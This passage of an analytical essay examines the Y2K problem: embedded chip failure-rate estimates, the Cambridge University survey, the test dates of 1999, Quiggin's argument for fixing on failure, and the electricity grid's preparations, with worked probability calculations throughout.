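For a machine with 100 chips, a chip failure rate of 2 per cent gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one fault, while a rate of 0.001 per cent gives a 0.1 per cent chance. Chips of the same model share their faults, so the faults would cluster in fewer machines than this calculation implies. Still, anyone who applied a chip failure rate to machines, or a machine failure rate to chips, could be wrong by a factor of dozens.

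### From 2 per cent to 0.001 per cent

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem described a dramatic revision. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasts had put the failure rate for embedded chips at 2 to 3 per cent. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001 per cent. For 50 billion chips, the change is from a billion failures or more to half a million:

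50 billion × 0.02 = 1 billion

50 billion × 0.00001 = 500,000

The committee did not name the forecasters or the tests, or define a failure, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from better evidence and how much from counting different things. Gartner's estimates, which Kyte presented by type of equipment, suggest that a change in what was counted may explain part of the fall.

| Type of equipment | Gartner's estimate |
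|---|---|
| Microcontrollers, found in over 80% of silicon devices | 1 in 100,000 will fail |
| Microprocessors mounted with a clock | 7% will misbehave briefly and 2% persistently |
| Microprocessors that reach a clock indirectly, as over a network | Under 0.25% will fail |
| Large embedded systems, such as factory or telephone controls | At least 35% will process some data wrongly by the end of 2001 |

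One in 100,000 is 0.001 per cent, so both of the committee's rates appear in Gartner's list, but for different types of chip. Nothing shows that the committee took them from there. If it did, it applied the rate for processors with clocks to every chip in the world in the early forecast, and the rate for door chimes and refrigerators in the later one.

A single average failure rate is a poor guide in any case. If 40 billion of the 50 billion chips were microcontrollers, 400,000 of them would fail at Gartner's rate. If one in a hundred of the other 10 billion was a processor with its own clock, and 2 per cent of those 100 million processors had persistent faults, there would be 2 million such faults. That is five times the number of microcontroller failures, from only 0.2 per cent of all chips. Owners needed to know which equipment had clocks, and they could not learn that from a worldwide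 rate.

### From a wrong date to a dangerous machine

Lifts were a common example. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) warned that if a lift's date changed to 1900, its maintenance schedule would go wrong and it would probably return to the first floor and stop. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. But a spokesman for the lift manufacturer Otis dismissed the idea as hogwash in AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite*. Turley explained that lift controllers often distinguish weekdays from weekends but have no reason to distinguish years. A controller that worked out the weekday from the date might take Saturday 1 January 2000 for Monday 1 January 1900 and run its weekday programme, which might make passengers wait a little longer.

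The two sides could agree that some lifts stored dates and still disagree about the danger, because a wrong date causes harm only if several other things are also true. The device must keep or receive a date, and its program must use the year. It must make a calculation that goes wrong in 2000, and the result must affect what the machine does. Finally, there must be no safe fallback, such as an automatic shutdown or an operator who can take over. The probability of a dangerous failure is the product of five terms:

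P(danger) = P(date) × P(year | date) × P(error | year) × P(control | error) × P(no fallback | control)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term after the first applies only to devices that have met the earlier conditions. The table follows 100,000 industrial controllers through the steps, using invented percentages.

| Step | Share of those left | Controllers left |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a date | 10% | 10,000 |
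| Uses the year | 40% | 4,000 |
| Calculates wrongly with it | 10% | 400 |
| Lets the error affect control | 20% | 80 |
| Has no safe fallback | 10% | 8 |

Only eight controllers, or 0.008 per cent, are dangerous. Counting every controller with a date as dangerous gives 10,000, which is 1,250 times too many, and stopping at the third step gives 400, which is 50 times too many. The second mistake was easy to make because compliance tests also stopped at the third step, so a device could fail even if it did nothing worse than print 1900 on a report. Thomas quotes British research from 1997 in which about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed such tests, rising to 15 per cent in factories and to between 50 and 80 per cent for the more sophisticated systems.

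Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, called such harmless errors "beancounting" failures and separated them from functional failures, in which the system crashes or hangs. He also showed why sophisticated systems did so badly. A date passes from the clock through the driver (the program that reads the clock), two sets of shared routines and the application itself, and all five must handle it correctly. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the whole chain has only a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵), so nearly a quarter of such systems would get the date wrong. Having more components raises the chance of a wrong date, but the later steps reduce the chance that a wrong date does harm, so a high rate of failed tests is compatible with a low rate of accidents.

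Real machines did sometimes pass through most or all of the steps. At the New Zealand aluminium smelter that shut down on the last day of 1996, the program subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366 and accepted only positive results. On the 366th day the result was zero. A testing expert at Microsoft described a milder case to The New York Review of Books. A factory computer that measures speed as items per unit of elapsed time would stop the assembly line if the elapsed time became negative. Restarting the computer would fix this, because both times used to calculate the elapsed time would then fall in year 00.

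The last step is the hardest to estimate because the fallback may have the same fault as the machine. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board gave the example of a chemical reactor whose stirrer stops, causing the reaction to run out of control. An emergency shutdown system should then intervene, but it might have a date fault too. If every fallback in the table shared its controller's fault, this common-mode failure would raise the number of dangerous controllers from eight to 80.

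### What companies found in their equipment

Thomas reproduces the clearest published count, which comes from the food company Kraft. Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines. About 83 of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or about three, had faults in 2000. The faults were in a subtraction routine and in the handling of leap days.

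Kraft found three faults in 832 controllers, a rate of 0.4 per cent. With so few faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.07 to 1.1 per cent, but all of it is below the Senate committee's early rate and far above its late rate of 0.001 per cent. Factory controllers are much more likely to use dates than the average chip, so Kraft's result does not refute the late rate, but it does show that a factory manager could not safely rely on it. Stopping a line was safe but expensive, and Kraft classed all its controllers as mission-critical because it had to stop any line it could not monitor and destroy food that might be undercooked.

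Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant in mid-1997 and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system, which checked passes, would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks that recorded working hours failed. Most of the car-making machinery worked, according to The New York Review of Books. Both of the systems that failed had an obvious use for dates.

The NZ Herald described similar results in Auckland. Michael De Coursey was responsible for 14,000 items of hospital equipment and found none that threatened a patient's health. Most non-compliant items needed only a new date setting. The US Food and Drug Administration had identified 4,053 high-risk medical products, but De Coursey doubted that its study was relevant to his hospitals. The list also does not show how many of those products a hospital owns, or what would happen to a patient if one failed.

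At a nearby sewage works, John Gunn found that most chips did not use their date functions, and he replaced any that seemed to depend on dates. "They may have caused problems but you can never be sure," he said. Replacing them was a sensible way to protect the plant, but it meant nobody would learn how many would have failed. Repairs like these make it harder to settle the later dispute over whether the danger was real.

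Some faults were serious. Thomas reports that a fault in the ground equipment of Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have stopped the missile from firing. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. BP Exploration said that a single error on its oil platforms justified its entire Y2K programme. These cases refute the claim that embedded systems were never at risk, but they don't establish a failure rate, because Thomas does not say how many devices the owners tested to find them. Where a count exists, serious faults were a small minority. At the Seabrook nuclear power station, 12 of 1,304 affected items had safety implications.

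A combination of faults was most worrying in the chemical industry. In December 1998 the Chemical Safety Board brought together more than 40 specialists and other interested parties. Chemical companies' checks had found no fault that could cause a catastrophic accident on its own, partly because plants have several layers of protection. The board could not say what several simultaneous faults might do. Its reassuring evidence came mainly from large companies, but everyone at the meeting thought the risk was greatest at small and medium-sized ones.

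### The argument over hidden clocks

Testers could miss a date if they did not know the device had a clock. Mark Frautschi, a consultant, told Peterson that many general-purpose timing chips counted years even in products that had no use for the year. Berger explained that a manufacturer could also build a clock into a custom chip, where an inspector looking for a separate clock chip would not see it.

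Berger's own company had found a case like this. Electricity companies use remote terminal units to collect readings from distant equipment, and one model had no recognisable clock on its circuit board but still used dates. Engineers confirmed this by replacing its processor with an emulator, which does the processor's work while recording each step.

A visible clock could be misleading too. A manufacturer might install a new clock chip with four-digit years but keep the old driver, which discarded the century. Berger suggested checking for this by connecting a logic analyser, which records electrical signals, and waiting for the processor to read the year. If the processor did not read the century at about the same time, the device almost certainly had a Y2K fault. The test required a specialist, so it was worth the cost mainly for owners with many identical units.

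*Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, published in Communications of the ACM, argued that a device without a clock could still have a Y2K fault. It could receive dates from another machine, or its manufacturer could have loaded a date along with the program. Programmers also reused old software, which might process dates that the new product did not need. Testing a device by setting its clock forward could miss faults, because programmers who had overlooked a situation when writing the code might overlook it again when testing.

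Less worried engineers replied that a hidden clock was harmless if nothing important depended on the year. Kyte said that microcontrollers did not keep track of the date, and predicted that no fax machine would stop working at midnight. Kopp, who had written embedded software, expected no effect in most systems, harmless faults in many and serious faults in a few.

Hidden clocks were also unlikely to fail together unless they were set to the right date. A clock that nobody has set starts from an arbitrary date and reaches its own year 2000 on some other day. The right date must come from an operator, another machine or the factory, and testers could look for the first two sources. Berger recommended monitoring the cables between machines for anything resembling a date, and his company was developing a device, the Y2K Sniffer, to do it. He admitted that this would miss equipment that created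 and used dates without sending them out.

The critics had found real ways for a fault to escape testing. Because they had no estimate of how often this happened, their argument justified keeping staff on hand at midnight but did not support a forecast of a billion failures.

Owners could also protect themselves without finding every clock. Kyte said that in 95 per cent of cases the best precaution was to switch the equipment off over the rollover. The Chemical Safety Board advised plants to postpone hazardous batches if they had not tested the process or the results were inconclusive, and to train staff to run continuous processes by hand. But safety incidents at chemical plants are five times as common during start-up as in normal operation, and many large plants restarting together would put a heavy load on the electricity grid. The board therefore asked plant managers to coordinate their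 shutdowns and restarts with local power companies and emergency services.

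## Evidence available before the date: the Cambridge survey and the trial dates of 1999

Most estimates for chips and office software gave only the number of faults. To learn how much the faults would matter, someone had to go through a whole organisation and ask how each one would affect its work. Ross Anderson, who taught computer security and software engineering at Cambridge University, helped run such a survey there. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reported the results three weeks before the rollover. Several dates in 1999 provided other evidence, because they exposed computers to the year 2000, or to similar faults, months early.

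### Anderson's odds in July 1998

Anderson had reasons to expect both a disaster and a false alarm. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the rollover, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank went ahead and later spent a fortune on repairs. But in the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate wiped out the systems of hundreds of London firms, and Anderson knew of no report that any had gone out of business. Many papers he had read as a consultant, often sponsored by computer manufacturers, had claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers.

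In July 1998 Anderson gave the university's departments and colleges four probabilities, which he considered fairly typical of engineers working on Y2K.

| Outcome for Britain | Probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious national disruption | 5% | A power cut of more than 48 hours, or a failure of the banking system |
| Lesser but significant disruption | 15% | Loss of local utilities in some parts of the country |
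| Harm through business failures abroad | 60% | A shortage of memory chips, or a fall in share prices |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% | |

Anderson meant the 5 per cent only as an order of magnitude, large enough to justify a contingency plan. He had some evidence that local utilities were preparing unevenly. His own water company was spending about £30 million on repairs, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1 per cent of that. The 60 per cent came partly from Yardeni, who had predicted an end to the rise in share prices. Anderson thought this was the most likely way for failures abroad to hurt Cambridge. Treating the two men's forecasts as independent would therefore have counted some of the same evidence twice.

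The four probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so it is reasonable to score them as exclusive outcomes. With several outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all of them. If no measurable damage occurred, Anderson's score is

(0.05 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² + (0.60 − 0)² + (0.20 − 1)² = 1.025

A forecast of 25 per cent for each outcome would have scored better, at 0.75. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so neither number can be compared with Yardeni's 0.36.

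Anderson therefore did worse than a person with no opinion, but one event is weak evidence. Even if Anderson was exactly right to give "no measurable damage" a 20 per cent chance, the forecast would score this badly one time in five. If the harm had come from abroad, the same forecast would have scored 0.225. If a rival had given "no measurable damage" 80 per cent, a reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should favour the rival by four to one after a quiet rollover. That still leaves a 20 per cent chance that Anderson's odds were the better ones.

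### What the Cambridge departments found

The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, with 7,000 staff and a turnover of £300 million. Anderson thought these units might be more informative than a random sample of as many small and medium-sized firms, because their work was so varied. The colleges ran much like hotels, medical departments treated patients, engineers operated gas turbines, and one unit conducted flights for aerial photography. Each department's Y2K officer listed its systems, marked the critical ones, and either tested them or asked the supplier about them. The answers came back in early 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the others into five classes.

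| Class of system | Examples |
|---|---|
| Someone could reset the date by hand after the rollover | Most of the faulty PCs, some pH meters |
| The users did not care about the fault | A heart recorder that would put the wrong date on its tape |
| A late repair would inconvenience only the owners | Instruments that researchers had built themselves |
| The system would have failed, but the supplier sent a software patch in time | Magnetic resonance scanners and all other affected major equipment |
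| Nobody could patch the system, so the university replaced it | Radiation counters, two door-access systems, three intruder alarms |

None of the systems in the last class would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed the fault. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal one in half an hour. The accounts were a bigger problem. The university had begun to replace its old central system for paying suppliers, but the project ran late, so staff patched the old system instead. Some departments still had faulty programs of their own, which they had expected the new system to replace. They could get by with two copies of a program, one for orders placed up to mid-December and one for orders from January. They could also write cheques by hand, and Anderson's laboratory needed only 200 to 300 a month.

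Some departments used the survey to ask for new equipment. One wanted to replace PCs that another planned to keep by resetting the date, and one requested a microwave oven for its staffroom. Anderson therefore thought the returns were more likely to overstate the problem than understate it. On his web page for *The Millennium Bug*, he put the university's total Y2K spending at less than £200,000, or under 0.07 per cent of a year's turnover.

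He concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's work even if everyone had ignored them until January, and that a small business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally. The sample partly supports him. If 2 per cent of such organisations had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in 150 would be about 5 per cent (0.98¹⁵⁰), so a rate much above 2 per cent is unlikely. That calculation treats the departments as independent, but they shared suppliers and a central administration. Even a rate of 2 per cent would mean 20,000 firms with a serious fault in a country with a million small firms.

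The fourth class is a bigger difficulty because, when Anderson judged what would have happened without the survey, he left out the equipment that suppliers had patched. His findings suggest that a small customer could safely do little while manufacturers repaired their products, but not that the manufacturers could also have done nothing. Fifteen years later, in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, he said that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", though most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair.

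In December 1999 Anderson wrote that many things might break but few would matter much. He still expected some major failures at industrial plants around the world, thought that air transport might be mildly chaotic for months, and would not have been surprised if a well-known company collapsed. He had also heard rumours that at least one British bank was deceiving itself about its readiness. Although his view was reassuring overall, he expected more trouble than occurred. He gave no new probabilities, so nobody can score his revised view against the old one.

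Anderson thought the main direct risk to Britain had been public panic. One medical practice had started to prescribe 90 days' supply of essential drugs instead of 30. If every practice had done the same, supplies would soon have run out, even if no computers had failed.

Journalists heavily covered the warnings Anderson made in 1997 and 1998. When the university sent his reassuring findings to more than 400 media organisations on 15 December 1999, he got four radio interviews, three of them brief phone calls. People who followed Y2K in the news were therefore more likely to hear his early fears than the evidence that changed his mind.

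### The dates that passed in 1999

| Date in 1999 | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Programs would misread the year 99 as a code | No widespread failures |
| 1 April | Fiscal year 2000 began in Canada, Japan and New York State | No reported problems |
| 9 April | Programs would read the 99th day of 1999 as the code 9999 | No reported disruption |
| 1 July | Fiscal year 2000 began in 46 American states | One unrelated slip in Nebraska |
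| 21–22 August | The week counter of the satellite navigation system GPS returned to zero | Many older car navigation units in Japan malfunctioned |
| 9 September | Programs would read 9/9/99 as the code 9999 | No reported problems |

The new fiscal years were the best of these tests for office software, because budget programs had to accept dates in 2000. Officials were cautious about the results. In the Los Angeles Times' *Early Test of Y2K Bug Gets Passing Grade* (1999), a Canadian official pointed out that most government computers were still working in the old fiscal year on 1 April, so some transactions had yet to occur. New York had been working on its repairs for three years. Travel agents' airline booking systems had passed a similar test in February, when they began to sell tickets for travel after 1 January 2000.

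On 1 July, technicians in Nebraska accidentally erased about 2,500 arrest warrants while upgrading a database, then recovered them from backups. That was the only reported glitch in the 46 states, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999). But the states had appropriated $3.3 billion for Y2K work, and Ohio had spent the year running identical programs side by side, one in real time and the other with its clock set forward. Jones had warned that repairs would introduce new errors, and the quiet July was good evidence that the repairs worked. It was much weaker evidence about unrepaired programs.

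The quiet passing of 9 September 1999 gave neither pessimists nor optimists a reason to change their minds, because even the pessimists' theory did not make failures likely that day. Some old programs used four nines to mark the end of a file, but Time's *Computers Not Choking on 9/9/99* (1999) explained that computers usually store days and months with two digits, which makes the date 09/09/99. Donnelly (1999) reported from Hawaii that most experts had expected nothing to happen, and quoted a city computing director who called the date "a red herring".

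The GPS rollover was a better comparison, because the fault was real and its timing was known exactly. The satellites broadcast the date as a week number in ten binary digits, which can count only from 0 to 1,023. The count began in January 1980 and returned to zero at midnight Greenwich time on 21 August 1999. A receiver not designed to handle the reset could mistake the date for one almost twenty years earlier. Commercial Motor's *GPS error limited to faults in Japan* described hundreds of Japanese drivers reporting bizarre symbols and other malfunctions. One manufacturer, Pioneer, took about 600 calls and repaired the units for free. In *cheap GPS*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (1999) passed on a Japanese estimate of 95,000 affected units and a US Air Force report that the satellites and their control system had operated through the rollover without incident.

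The economist John Quiggin, one of Australia's few public sceptics about Y2K, saw the GPS rollover as evidence for his side. His 25-year retrospective, *Y2K*, notes that he made this point publicly in 1999. The rollover does support him on how much harm such a fault causes, since a driver can manage without a navigation unit. But it also affected tens of thousands of devices at once, which is the kind of common-mode failure that pessimists feared from Y2K.

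### Quiggin's inference from a quiet year

Quiggin used the experience of 1999 to argue that most organisations should have chosen fix on failure. He published sceptical newspaper columns that September and December, and gave the argument in full in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). It started from an estimate by Gartner that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999. If so, the other 65 per cent were still to come, or nearly twice as many. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best estimate of later critical failures was

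0 × (65 ÷ 35) = 0

Quiggin thought that this was true "even in the absence of additional remediation" and that the evidence was "clearly decisive by mid-1999". The argument is attractive because its main number comes from a firm that was forecasting serious trouble.

A best estimate of zero still leaves room for some failures. Suppose critical failures are independent, their expected total is λ, and a share *f* of them should occur in 1999. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the chance of seeing none that year is e^(−fλ). The largest total that fits a quiet year at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

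e^(−fλ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ f

Expected later failures = (1 − f) × λ ≈ 3 × (1 − f) ÷ f

With *f* at 35 per cent, the limit is about 5.6 later failures. That many would hardly have weakened Quiggin's argument, since even five or six critical failures worldwide would have strongly supported the sceptics. A change in *f* could weaken his argument much more.

Gartner's published figures for *f* varied. Its April 1999 forecast in Route Fifty was 25 per cent, mostly from July on. A Gartner vice president repeated that figure in May, in Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999). Computerworld's *Y2K effects last throughout 2000* (1999) reported that by the autumn Gartner expected about 25 per cent in the last three months of the year alone. Quiggin's retrospective puts the share before 2000 at around 30 per cent.

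| Share of critical failures already due | Largest expected number still to come |
|---|---|
| 35%, the figure Quiggin used in 2005 | 5.6 |
| 25%, Gartner's forecast in spring 1999 for the whole year | 9 |
| 12.5%, the most that this forecast allows by the end of June | 21 |
| 1%, for illustration | 297 |
| 0% | No limit |

If most of the 25 per cent was due in the second half of the year, less than 12.5 per cent was due by the end of June. The evidence was therefore weakest when Quiggin called it decisive, though even 21 critical failures would have been far fewer than Gartner predicted.

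These limits all assume that failures are independent. If one shared fault can stop a thousand systems together, a quiet year limits only the number of such faults. The figure of 5.6 would then allow up to 5,600 failed systems. A single date limit had caused an estimated 95,000 failures among the GPS receivers.

Repairs also complicate the argument. Organisations kept working on them until December, which made a quiet January more likely and helped Quiggin's forecast. But many of the systems that handled the year 2000 successfully in 1999 had already been repaired, so their record cannot show what would have happened if the work had stopped. Quiggin, writing as John Q, replied in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009), that many organisations had entered fiscal 2000 well before they finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. This is his best reply, but those organisations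 may already have fixed their budget programs, since they needed those first.

In a blog comment, a reader who had worked on Y2K for a grocery company described a more direct test. The project's leader moved the clocks on several test systems forward to 31 December 1999, and the systems could not issue purchase orders or invoices, or take delivery of goods. This single recollection does not establish how common such failures were or how long a repair would have taken after a real one. It describes unrepaired programs failing at essential work, which the fiscal-year dates were poorly suited to reveal.

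The share *f* also probably differed between kinds of system. Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), published by the US Department of Commerce in November, explained that errors before the rollover often affected forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation might manage without for a while. Most faulty embedded chips, by contrast, would fail at the rollover. Gartner also expected non-critical systems to have problems first. If only 1 per cent of critical failures were due in 1999, a year without any would be compatible with nearly 300 still to come. For a controller that could go wrong only at midnight on 31 December, the share was zero, so the quiet year gave no information about it. Its owner needed results from tests of similar equipment, such as Kraft's.

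### Early failures inside companies

Quiggin's count of zero also relied on companies to report their failures. The consultancy Cap Gemini regularly asked large American organisations whether they had already had a Y2K-related failure. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem cited the first two results below, and the others are from ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999).

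| Survey | Share that had experienced a failure |
|---|---|
| December 1997 | 7% |
| March 1998 | 37% |
| December 1998 | 55% |
| Spring 1999 | 72% |
| Summer 1999 | 75% |

The summer survey covered 144 corporations and 17 government agencies. The most common failures were financial miscalculations or losses, followed by interruptions to data processing. Only 2 per cent reported that a failure had disrupted their business. Computerworld's *Y2K glitches rise* gave examples from the spring. The retailer Sears could not schedule orders with one manufacturer for a few days after a partner introduced faulty code into a shared system. Jones told the magazine that a drug company had destroyed at least $500,000 worth of medicine because the packets had misprinted expiry dates.

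The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, quoted by Quiggin, later said that over 70 per cent of companies had glitches before the rollover and that the public was unaware of virtually all of them. The Council inferred that firms could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anyone. Companies might also have hidden their worst cases, but an analyst at Giga Information Group told Computerworld that, if so, they were hiding them "very, very well".

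The surveys helped to fill the largest gap in Jones's forecast, the share of faults that would matter. If 75 per cent of organisations had a failure and 2 per cent had a disruption, only about one in 37 of those with a failure had a disruption. The estimate is rough, because 2 per cent of 161 organisations is about three.

Quiggin's method, applied to that 2 per cent, gives very different answers depending on how much of the trouble is assumed to have occurred by the summer. If 35 per cent had occurred, another 3.7 per cent of organisations should expect a disruption later (2 × 65 ÷ 35), well below the 15 per cent of American organisations for which Gartner predicted a mission-critical failure. If only 10 per cent had occurred, the figure rises to 18 per cent (2 × 90 ÷ 10), slightly above Gartner's. A "business disruption" may not be the same as a mission-critical failure, but the result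 still depended heavily on a timing estimate that nobody could check.

The reported failures also lacked a baseline. Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software engineering at University College London, told the BBC that nobody had looked at "the background level of systems falling over". Software often fails for reasons unrelated to dates, and a company preoccupied with Y2K could easily mistake an ordinary fault for a date problem. Without knowing the normal failure rate, nobody could tell how many of the reported failures were additional.

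Brown and Campbell raised a further doubt about the reassuring cases. Date errors were usually minor on their own, but several at once could cause great confusion in an organisation that depended on computers. The failures of 1998 and 1999 had mostly come one at a time, as had the earlier date faults on Neumann's list.

Even so, Brown and Campbell predicted that Y2K would have no more than a passing effect on American growth, based on the early failures, reports on readiness and firms' strong incentives to protect themselves. The Australian Treasury had reached a similar judgement in March 1999. According to The Canberra Times, the Treasury called a foreign ministry paper on the threat "overly pessimistic" and argued that, unlike most economic shocks, this one had a known date, so firms could plan for it. By the autumn even Gartner's Marcoccio told Computerworld that in most regions he expected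 isolated technical failures, most of them soon solved. All three forecasters assumed that firms would go on preparing until the end of the year. Quiggin's forecast did not rely on that assumption, and a quiet January would be consistent with his forecast as well as theirs.

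## Electric power: the feared cascade

The quiet months of 1999 provided the least evidence about equipment that could fail only at midnight on 31 December. People were most worried about such equipment in the electricity grid. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem made electricity its top priority because little else works without it. Even a bank with perfect software would have to close if it lost power for long enough.

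Power and telephone networks also depended on each other. Telephone exchanges run on electricity, while utilities used telephone lines, microwave links and radio to monitor distant substations and control power stations. One large utility might depend on 40 to 50 telephone companies. In January 1999 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that sets standards for the grid, concluded that utilities could not test all these links from end to end (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Senate Hearing 106-44*, 1999). North America had over 3,200 electricity organisations and over 1,400 telephone and communications companies, which usually could not spare live circuits for tests. Each industry could therefore repair its own equipment without knowing whether it would work with the other's.

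Electric power is also unusually prone to cascading failure. Nobody can store electricity in large quantities, so operators must match generation to demand from moment to moment. Three grids covered most of the continent, and all the generators in each ran in synchrony. The Special Committee warned that the loss of a power station in Maine could affect Florida. The industry had set up NERC in 1968 because a cascading blackout had cut off nearly 30 million people.

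### From a wrong date to a blackout

The feared sequence began with date faults, but most of its later steps did not involve dates at all.

| Step | How it could happen | Did it depend on a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations or lines disconnect at midnight | Digital controls lock up, or protective relays misread the date | Yes |
| Operators lose sight of the grid | Control-centre computers or telephone links fail | Yes, partly in another industry's equipment |
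| Generation falls below demand | Too many stations have stopped at once | No |
| More stations and lines disconnect | Automatic devices protect them from overload or low frequency | No |
| The blackout lasts | Stations need outside power to restart, and crews cannot reach each other | Only if date faults also hamper the restart |

A protective relay detects a fault on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Relays normally keep a fault from spreading, but if many relays disconnect healthy lines at once, the remaining lines must carry the extra load and may disconnect too. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explained that the grid relies on automatic devices like these for protection because disturbances travel so fast.

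Utilities ran the grids so that losing one, two or three facilities would not start a cascade. David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told senators that Y2K might defeat this precaution if every relay of one model failed simultaneously, though he thought this extremely unlikely. The Special Committee found no comprehensive study of how many failures a grid could survive, and some experts suggested that failures at a very small percentage of utilities could endanger a whole grid if those utilities were in key locations.

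Old equipment was generally the safest. Most of the equipment that delivered power locally was electromechanical and had no clock. Many older power stations used analogue controls, which were also less likely to have date faults. NERC worried most about modern stations, where a digital system controlled everything from fuel and air to steam and turbines. Some of that system's calculations depended on time. Often only the manufacturer knew the system well enough to repair it, and every utility with that model needed the manufacturer's help in the same months.

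### What the reliability council found

The Department of Energy had no authority to make utilities prepare, so in May 1998 it asked NERC to assess them. By the end of November, NERC had reports from about 98 per cent of the electricity organisations in the United States and Canada. On average, the organisations that ran the main grids had completed 44 per cent of their repairs and tests, up from 28 per cent in August.

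The Special Committee thought NERC's early optimism went beyond its data, since 34 per cent of firms had no written plan that autumn. GAO reported that 46 per cent of the organisations running the main grids expected to miss the industry's deadline of June 1999, including 16 per cent that would not be ready until the last three months of the year. NERC telephoned many of the late organisations and learned that most were waiting for one to five items, or had counted systems the grid could do without. One utility, for example, planned to finish work on a generator during maintenance in September and did not need it for the rollover. These were the utilities' own accounts, and GAO did not check the survey data.

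NERC's findings about the faults were more informative than its progress figures. Most of the faults were wrong dates in logs and on screens. NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (August 1999) reported that fewer than 3 per cent of mission-critical components had shown any Y2K problem, and that more than 99 per cent of critical elements were ready. "Ready" meant suitable for use in 2000, so a device that printed the wrong year could still count as ready.

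The announcement did not separately count the faults that could have interrupted supply. It said only that "in most cases" Y2K did not affect the functions that kept electricity flowing, which implies that some faults did. NERC's January findings included a few tests in which an unrepaired digital control system locked up and might have shut down its generating unit. Most utilities found no relays that would have cut off power, which was reassuring because relays were Swanson's main example of a common-mode failure.

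The most realistic tests used generating units that were supplying customers at the time. Engineers at more than a dozen utilities moved as many clocks as they could forward to 2000, all at once, on more than 40 of these units. No fully repaired unit shut down because of a Y2K fault. Some utilities left the clocks in 2000 and kept generating, while others set them back 28 years.

Even a random sample of 40 units with no failures could have come from a population in which about 7 per cent would fail (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). These units were not a random sample, because they belonged to utilities confident enough to try the test. The results are good evidence that repaired stations would keep running, but they provide no evidence of what unrepaired stations would have done.

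### Peach Bottom and the nuclear plants

A blackout would have been especially dangerous for nuclear plants, because a reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down. In December 1998 the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to close any reactor that had not proved through full testing by 1 December 1999 that it was Y2K compliant. NIRS also asked for additional backup power at reactors and a full-scale emergency exercise at each utility. More backup power would have helped in any blackout, but closing reactors was risky, because nuclear plants generated 20 per cent of American electricity and the grid might need them on the night the date changed to 2000.

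Most American reactors had analogue protection systems, which the date could not affect. In July 1999, the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Safety Systems Are Y2K Ready* (1999) reported that none of the 103 operating reactors had a Y2K problem that directly affected its safety systems. Thirty-five reactors still had other Y2K work to finish, about a third of them on systems they needed to generate power.

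Testing could cause trouble too. In February 1999 a Y2K test at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, crashed monitoring computers for about seven hours. Operators use these computers to follow what a reactor is doing, so losing them is serious, though less serious than losing the equipment that shuts the reactor down. The crash caused no accident, but it showed that a date test could disable several computers together, and that recovery could take most of a working day even when the staff who had started the test were there.

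Peach Bottom was also slow to finish its repairs. Its owner, PECO Energy, was still reporting to the NRC after June on unfinished systems, including 3D Monicore, which calculates how power is distributed through the reactor core. Other reactors were also behind. According to GAO, the NRC reported later in 1999 that 75 of the 103 reactors were ready, up from 68 in July, and that all 103 had resolved any Y2K problems that could affect a safe shutdown.

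### Practising without telephones

Utilities practised working without telephone links because they could not test every one. In December 1998 PJM, which coordinated part of the eastern grid, simulated the loss of its voice and data links. Operators had to report by satellite phones that allowed only one person to speak at a time. Some did not know which screen showed the figures they needed, or how to describe which way power was flowing, problems that a test of the equipment alone would have missed.

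NERC organised continent-wide drills for 8–9 April and 8–9 September 1999. The April drill focused on backup communications and getting information from remote substations, with staff posted at important sites. Swanson described the September drill as a near dress rehearsal for New Year's Eve. Kentucky Living's *Passing the Y2K Test* described that drill at two power cooperatives. Field crews reported over backup two-way radios, and one cooperative, Big Rivers, found a noisy radio that needed repair.

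Utilities did not change grid operations during the April drill, and the drill dates themselves posed little threat. The drills therefore tested whether people could cope with lost communications, but not whether date faults would stop a power station.

NERC also planned to keep more generators running than usual at the rollover. On earlier New Year's Eves that fell on long weekends, demand had typically been 40 to 50 per cent of the yearly peak. With a peak of about 734,000 megawatts, that gives:

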